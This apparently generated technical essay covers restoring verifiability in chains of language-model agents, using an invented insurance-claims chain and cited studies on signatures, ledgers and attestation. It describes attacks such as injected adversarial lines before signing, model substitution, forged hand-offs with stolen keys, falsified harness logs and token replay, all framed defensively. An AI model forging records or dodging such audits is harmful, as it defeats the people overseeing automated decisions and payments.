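# Restoring verifiability in a chain of computational agents after an unverified step

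## What an unverified step does to the rest of a chain

An agent chain is a sequence of software agents in which each one's output is the next one's input, and the first input comes from a person or an organisation. Each agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes an instruction, may call outside tools such as a database or a payment service, and returns text or carries out an action. Companies link agents together because each then works on a shorter, narrower task, and because staff can audit or replace one without touching the rest. But tracing where the final result came from depends on every step, and for some steps nobody can confirm what the machine computed. Restoring verifiability means placing a check at or after such a step, so that people can rely on the later ones again.

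### Hand-offs, hashes and signatures

A hand-off is the message that passes from one agent to the next. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, describe a common layout in which an orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a brief for each of several subagents, and a merger combines their proposals into one final act, such as an access grant or a payment schedule. The user's requirements pass through several model-written messages, any of which can lose or change a requirement. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) have standardised how software formats and delivers these messages. Ghosh (2026) points out in *PCM* that neither protocol gives the receiver a way to check what the sender did without relying on the sender's own report.

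Cryptographic hash functions and digital signatures protect the messages themselves. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can recompute the string, and changing one character in the file changes it. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes.

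An interaction ledger is a tamper-evident record of the messages between agents, stored as signed hashes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a design in which each record holds the identities of the sender and receiver, hashes of the input and output, the random seed, the model version and the hash of the previous record. Both parties sign each record. If someone alters an earlier record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

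### A chain that pays insurance claims

In an invented example, a claims officer, v0, opens a claim for storm damage to a kitchen and signs the request. Agent v1 reads the file and writes a description of the damage. Agent v2 estimates the repair cost, using a model that another company hosts. Agent v3 applies the terms of the policy, which has a $500 deductible and pays at most $10,000. Agent v4 orders the payment. If v2 returns an estimate of $8,200, v3 approves $7,700 and v4 orders a transfer of that sum.

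The insurer can rerun v1, v3 and v4 and get the same outputs, but it cannot do this with v2. For that step, it sends a description to an outside provider's server and gets a number back. The provider supplies no proof of what ran there, and a second request may well return a different number. This makes v2 an unverified step, meaning that no confirmation of its computation is available, whether or not its output is right.

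Insurers already run chains of roughly this shape. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, in which seven specialised agents handle everything from coverage checks to fraud detection and a person makes the final payout decision. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of German pet insurance claims in 2025 were processed fully automatically, with no such person. The chain from v0 to v4 is closer to the pet insurance case, because nobody looks at it after the officer has opened the claim.

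### Who sent it, what ran, and is it right

Someone who receives the figure of $8,200 might want to know who sent it, whether the computation that v2 declares actually ran on the input in the record, or whether the kitchen will cost $8,200 to repair. People tend to use "verified" for all three without distinguishing them, but evidence that answers one question does very little to answer the others.

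A signature reliably verifies who sent a message, but it protects the content only from the moment of signing. Chen and colleagues tested signatures in a preregistered study on synthetic tasks, where the orchestrator listed the user's requirements in a manifest and ordinary code signed it. When an attacker rewrote the manifest in transit, decisions based on unsigned manifests violated a requirement 79.2% of the time, while those based on signed manifests never did. The researchers then attacked before the signing step, using a single adversarial line. Decisions that violated a requirement rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with one small open model, Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another, gemma-4-12b. Under this attack, every decision that violated a requirement relied on a manifest that was already corrupt when the code signed it. The attack used fixed templates against small models, so the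 percentages may not carry over to other systems, but signatures should fail to catch this kind of earlier corruption in those systems too.

Ghosh's benchmark contains 712 false claims of the kind one agent might make to another, such as a report that software tests passed when they had not. A receiver using plain A2A accepted all 712, and models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712. A valid signature does not show that a report is true, because an agent with a valid key can sign a false one.

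Behavioural verifiability means that someone else can confirm that an agent ran its declared computation on its recorded input. Zhou shows that verifying the sender's identity does not establish this. Zhou staged seven attacks on a five-agent research pipeline with live model calls. In one, the analysis agent kept its valid certificate and the correct model name but returned attacker-controlled text instead of running the model. The certificate checks passed, and Zhou's system could detect the swap only by rerunning the declared model on the stored input. The rerun's output matched the agent's at almost no character position, far below the 85% required to pass.

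For a hosted model like v2's, the doubt is practical. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints from three "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where they get them. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those typical of known models. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprints are probabilistic evidence. Unofficial resellers are also close to the worst case, so an insurer under contract with the model's developer should expect better.

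Even so, a mismatch can occur without fraud. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) list misconfiguration and cost control, along with misrepresentation, as reasons a gateway may serve a different model from the one it advertises. Their live audit flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that nominally served the same model. They traced the differences to quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, and to low-level software. An honest provider may therefore run something other than what v2's certificate declares.

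Whether the estimate is right is a separate question. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes *computational verification*, which establishes that an output meets a stated specification given the inputs, from *semantic verification*, which would establish that the output is correct about the world. Koomullil attempts only the computational kind, because the semantic kind requires a formal description of the world. Suppose the provider ran v2's declared model faithfully and at full precision, but the model had no information about kitchen prices in the claimant's town. The run would pass any check of behaviour, and the estimate would still be wrong. An impostor model may also produce the right figure.

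### The adversary, the definition and the theorem

In a March 2026 paper, Zhou, the sole author, who works at the company Genupixel Technology, presents a theorem about how an unverified step affects the whole chain. The theorem is one part of a governance system that Zhou proposes.

The theorem assumes an attacker with limited computing power who controls the network and can take over a bounded number of agents, create rogue agents with fresh keys, change an agent's tools without altering its credentials, and fabricate or modify ledger records. The attacker cannot forge signatures, break the hash function, or compromise people or organisations. The power to take over agents matters most for the proof, because whoever controls v2 also holds its genuine key and certificate, and so can run any model and sign the output.

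The exclusion of people and organisations matters just as much, because it makes the claims officer a trust anchor, a party that the verifier accepts without further proof and from which verification starts. Zhou openly states this as an assumption and relies on the usual key management precautions to defend it. If someone steals the officer's key, no later step in the chain will help.

Each agent's certificate also carries a reproducibility commitment, at one of three levels. *Full* means that a rerun on the same context and seed gives an identical output. *Statistical* means that a rerun agrees with the original to at least a set degree. *None* means no commitment. Zhou then defines the chain verifiability depth of a chain v0 → v1 → … → vₙ as the position of the first agent that makes no commitment:

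CVD(vₙ) = min { j ≥ 1 : vⱼ is an agent with level *none* }

If every agent in the chain has a commitment, the depth is n. In the claims chain, v2 is the first agent without a commitment, so CVD(v4) = 2.

Under the Chain Verifiability Theorem, if the depth k is less than n, then for every agent vᵢ after vₖ, nobody can verify that its output originates from a legitimate computation chain rooted at v₀. This holds even if vᵢ itself has a full commitment.

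Zhou proves it by induction, starting with the agent immediately after the break, which is v3 in the claims chain. Let x be v1's description of the damage, M₂ the model v2 declares, M₃ the program v3 declares, and e the estimate v2 actually sent.

1. Nobody can rerun v2, so nobody can tell whether e equals M₂(x). The signature and the certificate are in order either way.
2. Agent v3 receives e and returns $7,700. A verifier reruns v3 on e and gets $7,700 again. This establishes that $7,700 = M₃(e).
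3. The verifier wanted to establish that $7,700 = M₃(M₂(x)), since only this ties the sum to the officer's file. To get there from step 2 one needs e = M₂(x), which is the fact that step 1 left open.

By induction, the failure extends to every later agent in the chain. Suppose vᵢ₋₁ is an agent after the break whose output nobody can trace to v0. The next agent, vᵢ, takes that output as its input. Rerunning vᵢ shows that it processed the input faithfully, but not where the input came from, so nobody can trace the output of vᵢ to v0 either. In the example, this step extends the failure from v3 to v4. The same reasoning would apply to forty more agents, even if every one were perfectly reproducible.

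The rerun in step 2 depends on knowing what input v3 received. Zhou's ledger contains a record of the hand-off that v2 and v3 both signed, so v3 cannot later substitute a more convenient input. This protection fails if the attacker controls both v2 and v3, since they can then sign the same false record. Zhou concedes this but replies that the chain had already lost its verified origin before v3.

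### Which statements about v3 and v4 survive

The theorem rules out one kind of statement about the later agents. It does not rule out others, some of which are useful to an insurer. The division below follows from the definitions, though Zhou does not make it, and assumes that the attacker does not also control v3 or v4.

| Statement | What supports it | With v2 unverified |
|---|---|---|
| v3 sent the approval and v4 sent the payment order | Signatures | Survives |
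| v3's declared program turns an estimate of $8,200 into an approval of $7,700 | Rerun of v3 | Survives |
| v4's declared program turns that approval into an order for $7,700 | Rerun of v4 | Survives |
| If the repair costs $8,200, the policy pays $7,700 | Rerun of v3, and a reading of its rules against the policy | Survives |
| The payment is within the $10,000 limit | The same, plus policy terms that v2 cannot alter | Survives on that condition |
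| The $7,700 follows from the officer's file by the declared steps | Confirmed runs of v1, v2, v3 and v4 | Lost |
| The $7,700 is the right amount | Evidence about the repair cost itself | Open, as it would be in a fully verified chain |

The statements that still hold are either about one agent and the input it received, or true regardless of what v2 sent. The payment limit is of the second kind. Whoever controls v2 can raise the payment to $10,000 or lower it to nothing, but cannot exceed $10,000 because v3 applies the same cap to every estimate. The insurer cannot tell whether this payment is legitimate, but it knows that it can lose at most $10,000 on it.

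That bound holds only if the officer's signed request travels with the claim and v3 checks the officer's signature itself. Otherwise, an attacker at v2 could substitute the policy number of a more generous policy, because everything v3 receives in a strict chain has passed through v2. Signatures suit this job because, as Chen and colleagues note, anyone with the public key can still check one after the message has gone through relays, queues or logs.

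Koomullil defends conditional guarantees of this sort, arguing that an auditor can see the condition and refuse it, which is impossible when a system folds the same uncertainty into a confidence score. The argument holds for a statement like "If the repair costs $8,200, the policy pays $7,700", which is true and checkable, and an auditor can see exactly which half needs further evidence. But v4 does not issue a conditional payment. It pays the money on the unverified assumption that the repair costs $8,200.

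### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem concerns the origin of a result, not the probability that v2 misbehaved. The depth is 2 whether the host is a careful laboratory or an anonymous reseller. A result can also have full depth and still be wrong, as in the example of the model with no knowledge of local prices.

Correctness declines gradually along a chain, whereas verified origin is lost all at once at the first break, and a second break further down leaves the depth unchanged. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the standard calculation for correctness: if the steps fail independently and step k succeeds with probability rₖ, the whole chain succeeds with probability r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ. Four agents that are each right 95% of the time give a chain that is right about 81% of the time. A check that catches a fraction c of one agent's errors raises that agent's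 success rate from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − c), so a check that catches 80% of errors raises 95% to 99%. Independence is an idealisation, as the paper acknowledges, but the decline is still gradual, and a partial check still gives a partial improvement.

Measurements of real errors suggest that later agents are poor at correcting early faults. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports that false statements survived a sequential pipeline 60.7% of the time with no verification and 58.4% of the time with a check only at the end. It attributes this to intermediate agents rewriting the material and destroying the information a checker would need. In the failures analysed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), errors showed a median of five recorded hops after they entered. The claims chain has only four agents, so an error that took that many hops to show would appear after the money had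 gone. Both papers measure wrong content rather than unverifiable computation, so they don't directly support the theorem, but they give reason to doubt that v3 or v4 would notice a strange estimate.

The proof is also less substantial than the word "theorem" may suggest. Zhou does not separately define a legitimate computation chain. On the natural reading, an output has a verified origin when someone can confirm every run from v1 up to the agent that produced it. If one of those runs cannot be confirmed, neither that agent's output nor any later output has a verified origin, and the induction only spells this out link by link. On a looser reading, where only the final value counts, the theorem would be false. Suppose v3 paid a flat $1,000 on every claim. Its output would be the same with or without tampering at v2, and rerunning v3 alone would confirm the amount. A direct check of a result,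 where one exists, can likewise confirm the value without confirming every earlier run.

This result follows from the definitions but is still useful to whoever pays for the checks. For example, an insurer that spends its budget on stronger verification of v3 and v4 recovers none of the verifiability lost at v2.

The definition of depth has a flaw that Zhou does not mention: the depth is n both when the chain has no break and when the first break is at the last agent. In the insurer's chain, CVD(v4) would be 4 if all four agents were checkable, but also if the insurer fixed v2 and moved v4 to an uncheckable model. The theorem is unaffected because it applies only to depths below n. But Zhou describes a depth of n as a "fully verifiable chain", and an auditor who reads it that way will approve a payment agent whose run nobody can confirm. Zhou's design advice makes this case likely, because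 it puts the least reproducible models at the end of a chain, which is often where the system acts on the world. Setting the depth to n + 1 when no break exists would remove the ambiguity.

A second difficulty is deciding what counts as a break. The formula depends only on the reproducibility commitment, which concerns whether a rerun *could* check the agent. An agent with a full commitment therefore counts as verifiable even if nobody reruns it. An agent whose outputs vary from run to run counts as a break if its level is *none*, even if its hardware can prove what code it executed. Yet Zhou elsewhere accepts such hardware as satisfying the same requirement. A wider definition is more useful, in which a step is unverified when no confirmation of its run is available by any method.

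Zhou devotes one sentence to repairing a break. If a chain must include an agent with no commitment, it needs a verification boundary, a point at or after the unverified step where a check lets later steps be trusted again. Zhou names three forms of boundary: a human in the loop, attestation by a trusted execution environment (TEE), and dual execution. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Dual execution means running the same step twice and comparing the outputs.

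None of the paper's experiments breaks a chain and then repairs it. The replay experiments measure how often a rerun exposes a substituted model, the paper lists integration with TEEs as future work, and no test includes a human reviewer. The theorem locates the damage at v2 but provides no evidence that any of the three repairs would undo it.

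## Finding the break and keeping it visible

The insurer knows in advance that v2 is the weak step in its claims chain, but an auditor examining a disputed payment from a chain of twenty agents run by several companies doesn't know which step is weak. The auditor has to find the first agent whose run nobody can confirm, then make sure that whoever acts on the result knows about it. Finding the agent takes careful record-keeping. Passing on the warning is harder because language models rewrite the messages along the way.

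### Walking the ledger from the trust anchor

The interaction ledger holds one record for each hand-off. In Zhou's design, a record contains the hashes, seed and model version, along with a sequence number, a timestamp, hashes of both agents' certificates and a hash of the agent's tool list. Storing only hashes protects the claimant's privacy, but somebody has to keep the original messages for as long as a dispute might arise.

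Zhou lists five steps for reconstructing what happened in a chain. An auditor can run them one hand-off at a time, starting from the claims officer's signed request:

1. Find the record of the hand-off into the next agent.
2. Check both signatures on the record and its hash link to the previous record.
3. Get the original message from the sender, hash it, and compare the result with the hash in the record.
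4. Check that the agent's certificate was valid at the time, and read its declared reproducibility level.
5. If the level is *full* or *statistical*, rerun the agent on that message and compare the outputs.

The walk stops at the first failure. A level of *none* counts as a failure unless other evidence, such as an attestation from trusted hardware, confirms the run. In the claims chain, the hand-off from v0 to v1 passes and the rerun of v1 matches. The record of the hand-off from v1 to v2 also passes, but the level on v2's certificate is *none*, so the walk stops at v2.

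The auditor should record why the chain breaks as well as where. A bad signature or a broken hash link suggests tampering, but a level of *none* gives no evidence about v2's conduct either way. A rerun may fail because the model was substituted or because the declared model's outputs vary between runs. After repairing v2, the insurer needs to walk the chain again, because the first walk never reached v3 or v4.

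One ledger can serve many chains, so consecutive records may concern different claims. To follow a single claim, the auditor matches each receiver with the next sender, and the hash of each output with the hash of the next input. On a laptop, Zhou's prototype took 448 microseconds to add a record and 3.46 seconds to audit 100,000 of them, far less time than rerunning the models would take.

### Why both parties sign

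A rerun can check a step only if it uses the input that step originally received. The sender's signature prevents v3 from later giving the auditor a more convenient estimate than the one it received.

The receiver's signature keeps the sender from changing the figure afterwards. If v2 sent $8,200 and the kitchen turns out to need $4,000 of work, v2 could sign a new record showing $4,000 and leave v3 to explain the overpayment, but that record would lack v3's signature. When both have signed, either party can prove what passed between them, unless one attacker controls both.

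### Records that are missing

A chain can also break where every agent is reproducible. If the ledger has no record of the hand-off from v1 to v2, nobody has an authenticated input on which to rerun v2, and everything after v2 inherits the gap. Zhou calls the position of the first such gap the chain auditability depth:

CAD(vₙ) = min { j ≥ 1 : the ledger has no record of vⱼ₋₁ → vⱼ }

If no record is missing, the depth is n. (The formula also gives n when only the last record is missing. The verifiability depth has the same ambiguity, and using n + 1 when no record is missing would again remove it.) A rerun needs both a reproducible agent and a recorded input, so the usable depth of a chain is min(CVD, CAD). Suppose the insurer replaces v2's model with a fully reproducible one, which raises the verifiability depth from 2 to 4. If the record of the hand-off from v0 to v1 is missing, the usable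 depth stays at 1.

Hash links expose the deletion of a record that a later record refers to, but they cannot reveal that an action was never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this by showing that leaving out an action changes neither the signed entries nor any independent checkpoint of them, so both still verify. Designers of such logs tend to acknowledge this limitation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal, and Zhou assumes that the ledger's operator will not selectively omit records.

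Records also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a ledger silently lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% with eight. If each of the four hand-offs in the claims chain independently lost its record at the lower rate, about a third of claims would lose at least one record. At the higher rate, more than three quarters would. A single operator who puts the writes in order, as in Zhou's design, should avoid this fault.

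*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what does expose an omission. It examines the harness, the code that runs an agent, calls its tools and usually writes its log. None of the 16 agent frameworks it audited let an outsider check the log without trusting the software that wrote it. The researchers then gave one harness a hash chain over its own log and made it falsify the log, omitting a model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified every time. Another harness, SWE-agent, left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, with no tampering.

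The researchers' sandbox kept a separate account of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the logs with this account exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Closer reading of the logs was less effective, with the best model reader noticing about half of the altered records and a panel of people about a third.

If two parties sign a hand-off and each keeps a copy, the copies can provide the same kind of second account. If the operator drops the record, v1 or v2 can still produce it. But comparing the copies checks only what passed between the parties. The insurer can log what it sent to v2's host and what came back, but neither log shows which model ran in between.

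### What a stolen key can do to the record

Once someone steals a key, it matters whose signature a hand-off needs. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compare three designs for agents run by different companies. They call the agent that hands over work the parent and the one that receives it the child.

In a signed linked list, the child's company signs a record that contains the hash of the parent's record. In a Merkle chain, it signs one hash computed over all the records so far. The records are arranged as a tree so that someone can later prove that a record belongs to the set without showing the rest. In a co-signed graph, both companies sign one statement covering the parent's record and every field of the child's except the signatures.

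Now suppose a thief has v2's key. The thief can write an estimate for a claim that v1 never sent to v2, insert the correct hash of v1's record, and sign. The linked list and the Merkle chain accept the forgery because they don't require v1's consent, but the co-signed graph does, so it rejects the forgery.

| Attacker's key and aim | Signed linked list | Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
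| Child's key: name a parent that never delegated the work | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Parent's key: rewrite the parent's record after a child has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| One company's key: rewrite all later records within that company | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both keys: invent a hand-off between two companies | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Mean time to check the ancestry | 24.3 µs | 72.7 µs | 499.2 µs |

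Two signatures therefore help only when two separate parties hold the keys. If the insurer runs v3 and v4 under a single key, whoever steals that key can rewrite both their records in any of the three designs. Zhou mentions that an outsider could store a hash of the ledger at regular intervals. This would at least expose a rewrite of records older than the last stored hash.

As long as the keys stay secret, all three designs resist edits to the chain's structure. Liu and Yu's verifier rejected all 27,000 altered chains they gave it, but they treat this as a test of their code, not a measure of security. Each record also carries a signed count of its ancestors, so a verifier will detect a chain whose early records have been cut off. This gives partial protection against missing records.

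The co-signed graph is the slowest to check. The body of the paper gives the times in the table for a chain of depth five, but its abstract gives the same figures per hop. Even if the abstract is right, checking five hops takes only about 2.5 milliseconds. In a live workflow with a tool call and a local language model, tasks averaged 770.8 milliseconds without any evidence, 813.1 with the co-signed graph and 826.2 with the linked list. The linked list involves less signing, so its slower average probably reflects variation in the model's response time over only 30 tasks per design. On three cloud servers, creating the co-signed evidence took 3.651 milliseconds and checking it took 5.015, excluding time spent on encrypted connections and the model.

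The more serious drawback is that the parent must be online to sign during the hand-off. If it refuses or times out, the hand-off fails. An insurer can reasonably accept that for an estimate from another company, and keep the lower-overhead linked list for hand-offs between its own agents.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol called the Verified Execution Trace, which needs no second signature at hand-off. The sender signs a message that names the receiver and contains the hash of the previous message. The receiver commits only when it signs its own message to the next agent. Someone who stole v2's key still could not invent a parent, because the auditor checks that the parent's signed message names v2 as its receiver.

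Each agent passes on the task with the whole trace, which starts with the user's signed request. The next agent can check either its immediate sender's signature alone or every signature and hash back to the start. Laws and colleagues recommend the full check because its overhead is negligible compared with the model calls. It would also let v3 confirm the officer's request directly, which the $10,000 limit on the insurer's loss depends on. However, passing on the whole trace reduces privacy, because every agent sees all the earlier messages, whereas Zhou's ledger shows only hashes.

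An auditor using the protocol cannot always narrow blame to one agent. If v3 reports that v2's message had an invalid signature, either v2 sent a bad message or v3 is lying. Their records cannot show which, so the auditor names both. If a task never comes back, the auditor asks every agent for the longest trace it has seen and names the last sender and its intended receiver. At least one of them is at fault, assuming that messages arrive reliably and that malicious agents do not collude. The design extends to branching chains, where each message lists the hashes of all the messages it depends on.

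Neither Liu and Yu's record nor the Verified Execution Trace has a field for the random seed, which an exact rerun may need. For a chain that crosses company boundaries, a sensible record would combine Zhou's reproducibility fields with Liu and Yu's co-signature and ancestor count. None of the three papers tests that combination.

### Marking the break

Under Zhou's rule, when verifiability breaks at an agent, the ledger records a PARTIAL_VERIFIABILITY marker and every later agent inherits a lower trust tier. The tiers run from T0, reserved for people, to T3, and they determine which credentials an agent may use. An agent with no reproducibility commitment drops one tier, from T1 to T2 or from T2 to T3. If ordering a payment requires a T1 credential and the break at v2 lowers v4 to T2, v4 cannot order the payment. This restriction on credentials is the most useful part of the scheme because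 it works even if no model in the chain reads the marker or interprets it correctly.

Zhou only sketches the rest. The marker has a name but no format, and the ledger record has no field for it. Zhou does not specify how large the inherited penalty is, whether a second break adds to it, or whether a successful check removes it. None of the seven end-to-end attack tests covers the marker or the penalty. The fields below follow from what the walk has to establish and are not Zhou's.

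| Field | Value in the claims chain |
|---|---|
| First agent without a confirmed run | v2 |
| Reason | Level *none*, and no other evidence of the run |
| Record concerned | Hash of the record of the hand-off from v1 to v2 |
| Results affected | The estimate, the approval and the payment order |
| Check that lifted the mark | Empty until a check at or after v2 succeeds |

Nobody should rely on v2 to write this entry, and nobody has to, because v2's level is in its certificate and the certificate's hash is in the ledger. Any program with access to both can work out the mark for itself, so deleting the mark from a message achieves little. A level of *none* is also known before the chain starts, so the mark can be in place before v3 runs, whereas a failed rerun may be discovered only after v4 has paid.

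### How the mark gets lost

Most agents read text that another model wrote, often a summary or a stored note, rather than a ledger, so the warning has to survive in that text. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested whether it does. In Hu's set-up, one agent proposes an action and states that it is authorised, with an explicit label that nobody has verified this. Other models then summarise the message or compress it for storage, under ordinary instructions and with no attacker.

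Hu examined 60 summaries and 250 memory notes, each set written by five small open models. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged each text without being told which model wrote it. They classified whether the text preserved, weakened or lost a claim's unverified status, or omitted the claim entirely. The summarisers lost the status in 10–13% of outputs, depending on the judge, and lost or weakened it in 17%. The memory compressors lost it in 36–90%. When the status was lost, models deciding whether to approve an action generally approved risky ones more often.

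The summariser figure depends heavily on one model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest, lost the status in five to seven of its 12 summaries, while three of the other four never lost it. A larger model does not solve the problem for memory. Llama-3.1-8B lost the status in 90% of its memory notes but in none of its summaries, so the demand for brevity seems to matter more than the model's ability. The two judges agreed closely, but no person labelled the texts, and current commercial models may do better. Hu studied claims of authorisation, so it is an inference that notes about unconfirmed computations would lose their status as often, though there is no obvious reason a compressor would preserve it better.

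A caveat can survive in a summary without clearly qualifying the claim it applies to. Some summaries stated the authorisation as the main point and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end, where a reader might not connect the two. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a related confusion in coding agents whose working history had been replaced by a summary. Of 35 agents, 31 mentioned the compression or treated their earlier work as something reported to them. They still took the summary's verdict on one technical question as settled, and in the clearest cases as their own finding. A general warning that the material was second-hand did not make them track where each claim came from.

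### Status as data

One remedy is to write the status as a labelled field instead of a remark in brackets. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested this on 60 claims, each written both ways with the same content. A model had to compress eight notes into either 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the status in 30.3% of the labelled versions and 14.4% of the bracketed ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help. The label is an easy improvement, but with such tight word limits Haiku still lost the status of more than two thirds of the labelled claims, often along with the claim itself.

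Hu's results suggest that even the improvement is unreliable. After one pass through Qwen2.5-7B, the status survived in 85–88% of cases when it was a field in JSON, a common data format, and in 20–25% when it was ordinary prose. With Llama-3.1-8B the order reversed, and the status survived in 10% of cases as a JSON field and 100% as prose. Each figure rests on 40 items, but the gaps are too wide to be chance. An insurer that tested its format on one model could lose nearly all its warnings by switching to the other.

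In both studies, whether the status survives depends on a model, and that is worth changing. Hu recommends attaching the status to the specific claim as structured data, so that the deciding component reads it directly before approving an action. Hu does not build such a system. In the claims chain, ordinary code would copy the mark from record to record, whatever text the models exchange. Before v4 could use the payment credential, the same code would check the mark and refuse access if nothing had lifted it.

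Two other proposals indicate what such a record should cover. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends that every write to an agent's memory include its source, author, supporting evidence, the transformation applied, a confidence level and later revisions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a hash-chained record each time information moves, including when software compresses an agent's history. At an illustrative 512 bytes per record, a run with a thousand such moves would produce about half a megabyte, which is too little to justify leaving the mark in prose to save storage.

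The remaining difficulty is whether to mark whole messages or individual claims. Code can easily detect that v3 received a marked message and mark everything v3 sends. That is safe, but it also marks statements that never depended on v2, such as the payment limit. Marking individual claims would be more accurate, but once a model has blended several inputs into one paragraph, code cannot determine which input each sentence came from. For the payment, marking everything v3 sends is enough, since the $7,700 clearly depends on v2's estimate.

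## What a check must establish before later steps can be trusted again

Once the insurer has marked the break at v2, v4 cannot pay until a check lifts the mark. Zhou names three forms of boundary that could lift it but does not specify what each must establish. Most of the answer follows from the proof of the chain theorem, where the missing fact is whether e, the estimate v2 sent, equals M₂(x), the output of v2's declared model on v1's description.

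### Supplying the missing fact or replacing it

Zhou lists human review, attestation and dual execution together, but they establish different things. Attestation provides evidence about the execution, because trusted hardware signs a statement of which code it ran while v2 was working. A cryptographic proof of the computation also provides evidence about the execution. Dual execution recomputes M₂(x). If the second run uses a different model, agreement is a reason to believe the estimate, but it does not show that M₂ produced it.

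A human reviewer, such as a loss adjuster, endorses the estimate but does not establish what ran at v2. The reviewer examines the estimate and takes responsibility for it, becoming a new trust anchor. Using a program to test the estimate against a price list is also endorsement, on the authority of whoever compiled the list.

The kind of repair determines where later guarantees begin. If an attestation or an exact rerun confirms v2, and v1 is also confirmed, the $7,700 again follows from the claims officer's file by the declared steps, though the insurer also has to trust the hardware maker or whoever did the rerun. After an endorsement, the $7,700 follows only from an estimate that the adjuster accepted. The adjuster takes the place of v0, and the verified chain runs from the adjuster through v3 to v4. Zhou's formula has no term for this change of starting point, and CVD(v4) stays at 2,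 so an auditor has to record the boundary separately and count from there.

Endorsement has a long history in computer security. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) proposes rules to keep unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. Under the strict rule, a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own, so v3 could not read v2's estimate at all. Under the low-water-mark rule, v3 could read the estimate but would drop to the estimate's integrity level, much as Zhou's later agents inherit a lower trust tier. Neither rule provides a way to raise the integrity of data, but David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model, based on commercial practice, does. In that model, a certified procedure may take in unchecked data but must either turn it into trusted data or reject it, as an adjuster does when accepting or rejecting v2's estimate.

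### Five conditions

A check has to work even if the attacker in Zhou's theorem controls v2. Five conditions follow from this. They are an inference from the theorem and related work on agents, and Zhou does not state them.

1. The evidence covers the input v2 actually received and the output it actually sent.
2. The evidence rests on a root of trust that v2 does not control.
3. The next agent, v3, consumes exactly the bytes that passed the check.
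4. The evidence was made for this run.
5. The check covers whatever the chain has done or stored since the break, or somebody undoes it.

Evidence about the wrong object can look sound. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that redesign a battery cooling plate. An agent changes the plate's geometry, builds a mesh from it and runs a simulation. If the simulation still uses the old mesh, it finishes normally and produces a well-formed report about the wrong plate. The equivalent in the claims chain is proof that v2's model ran faithfully on a description of someone else's kitchen. To rule this out, the evidence must include hashes of x and e that match the ledger. It must also cover anything else v2 wrote that a later agent reads, such as a note in shared memory.

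The root of trust matters because the attacker can sign anything in v2's name. We therefore can't trust v2's statement that it ran M₂, or a second run on a server that v2's host controls. A check must at least be outside the attacker's control. Two checks that meet this requirement may still share an honest mistake, and Wang and colleagues warn against counting two reports as independent when both rely on the same faulty mesh.

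Data can also change between the check and its use, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 66 user tasks for studying this vulnerability in agents. It combines three defences: rewriting prompts, monitoring data for changes, and fusing tools so that nothing can intervene between two calls. Together they reduced the vulnerability rate in executed tasks only from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found just two papers on the problem. The claims chain is an easier case because an estimate is a fixed message, unlike a web page that somebody else can edit. The check can include the hash of the estimate it accepted, and v3 can reject any estimate whose hash doesn't match.

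Matching hashes do not show that evidence is fresh. If two claims contain the same description, evidence from one will fit the other. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a similar weakness in approvals, using a single-use token. A manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and uses the same token to delete another customer's data. The attack worked in both trials when the server checked only the token's signature, and failed when the server also kept a list of used tokens. The insurer's evidence should therefore contain the claim number and a random value chosen for this run, and the verifier should record which values it has accepted.

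### A verdict on each requirement

A check can meet all five conditions and still be useless, for example if the adjuster approves every estimate. Its quality depends on what it tests and what happens when evidence is missing.

Wang and colleagues separate coverage, which is whether the required evidence exists, from judgment, which is whether the evidence supports the result. In one of their simulations, all the required evidence existed but did not support the result. Their rule rejects a result if any violation is confirmed. If no violation is confirmed but a required fact is unknown, the result has to wait. The rule accepts a result only if there are no violations, no required facts are unknown, and the positive conditions for the decision hold.

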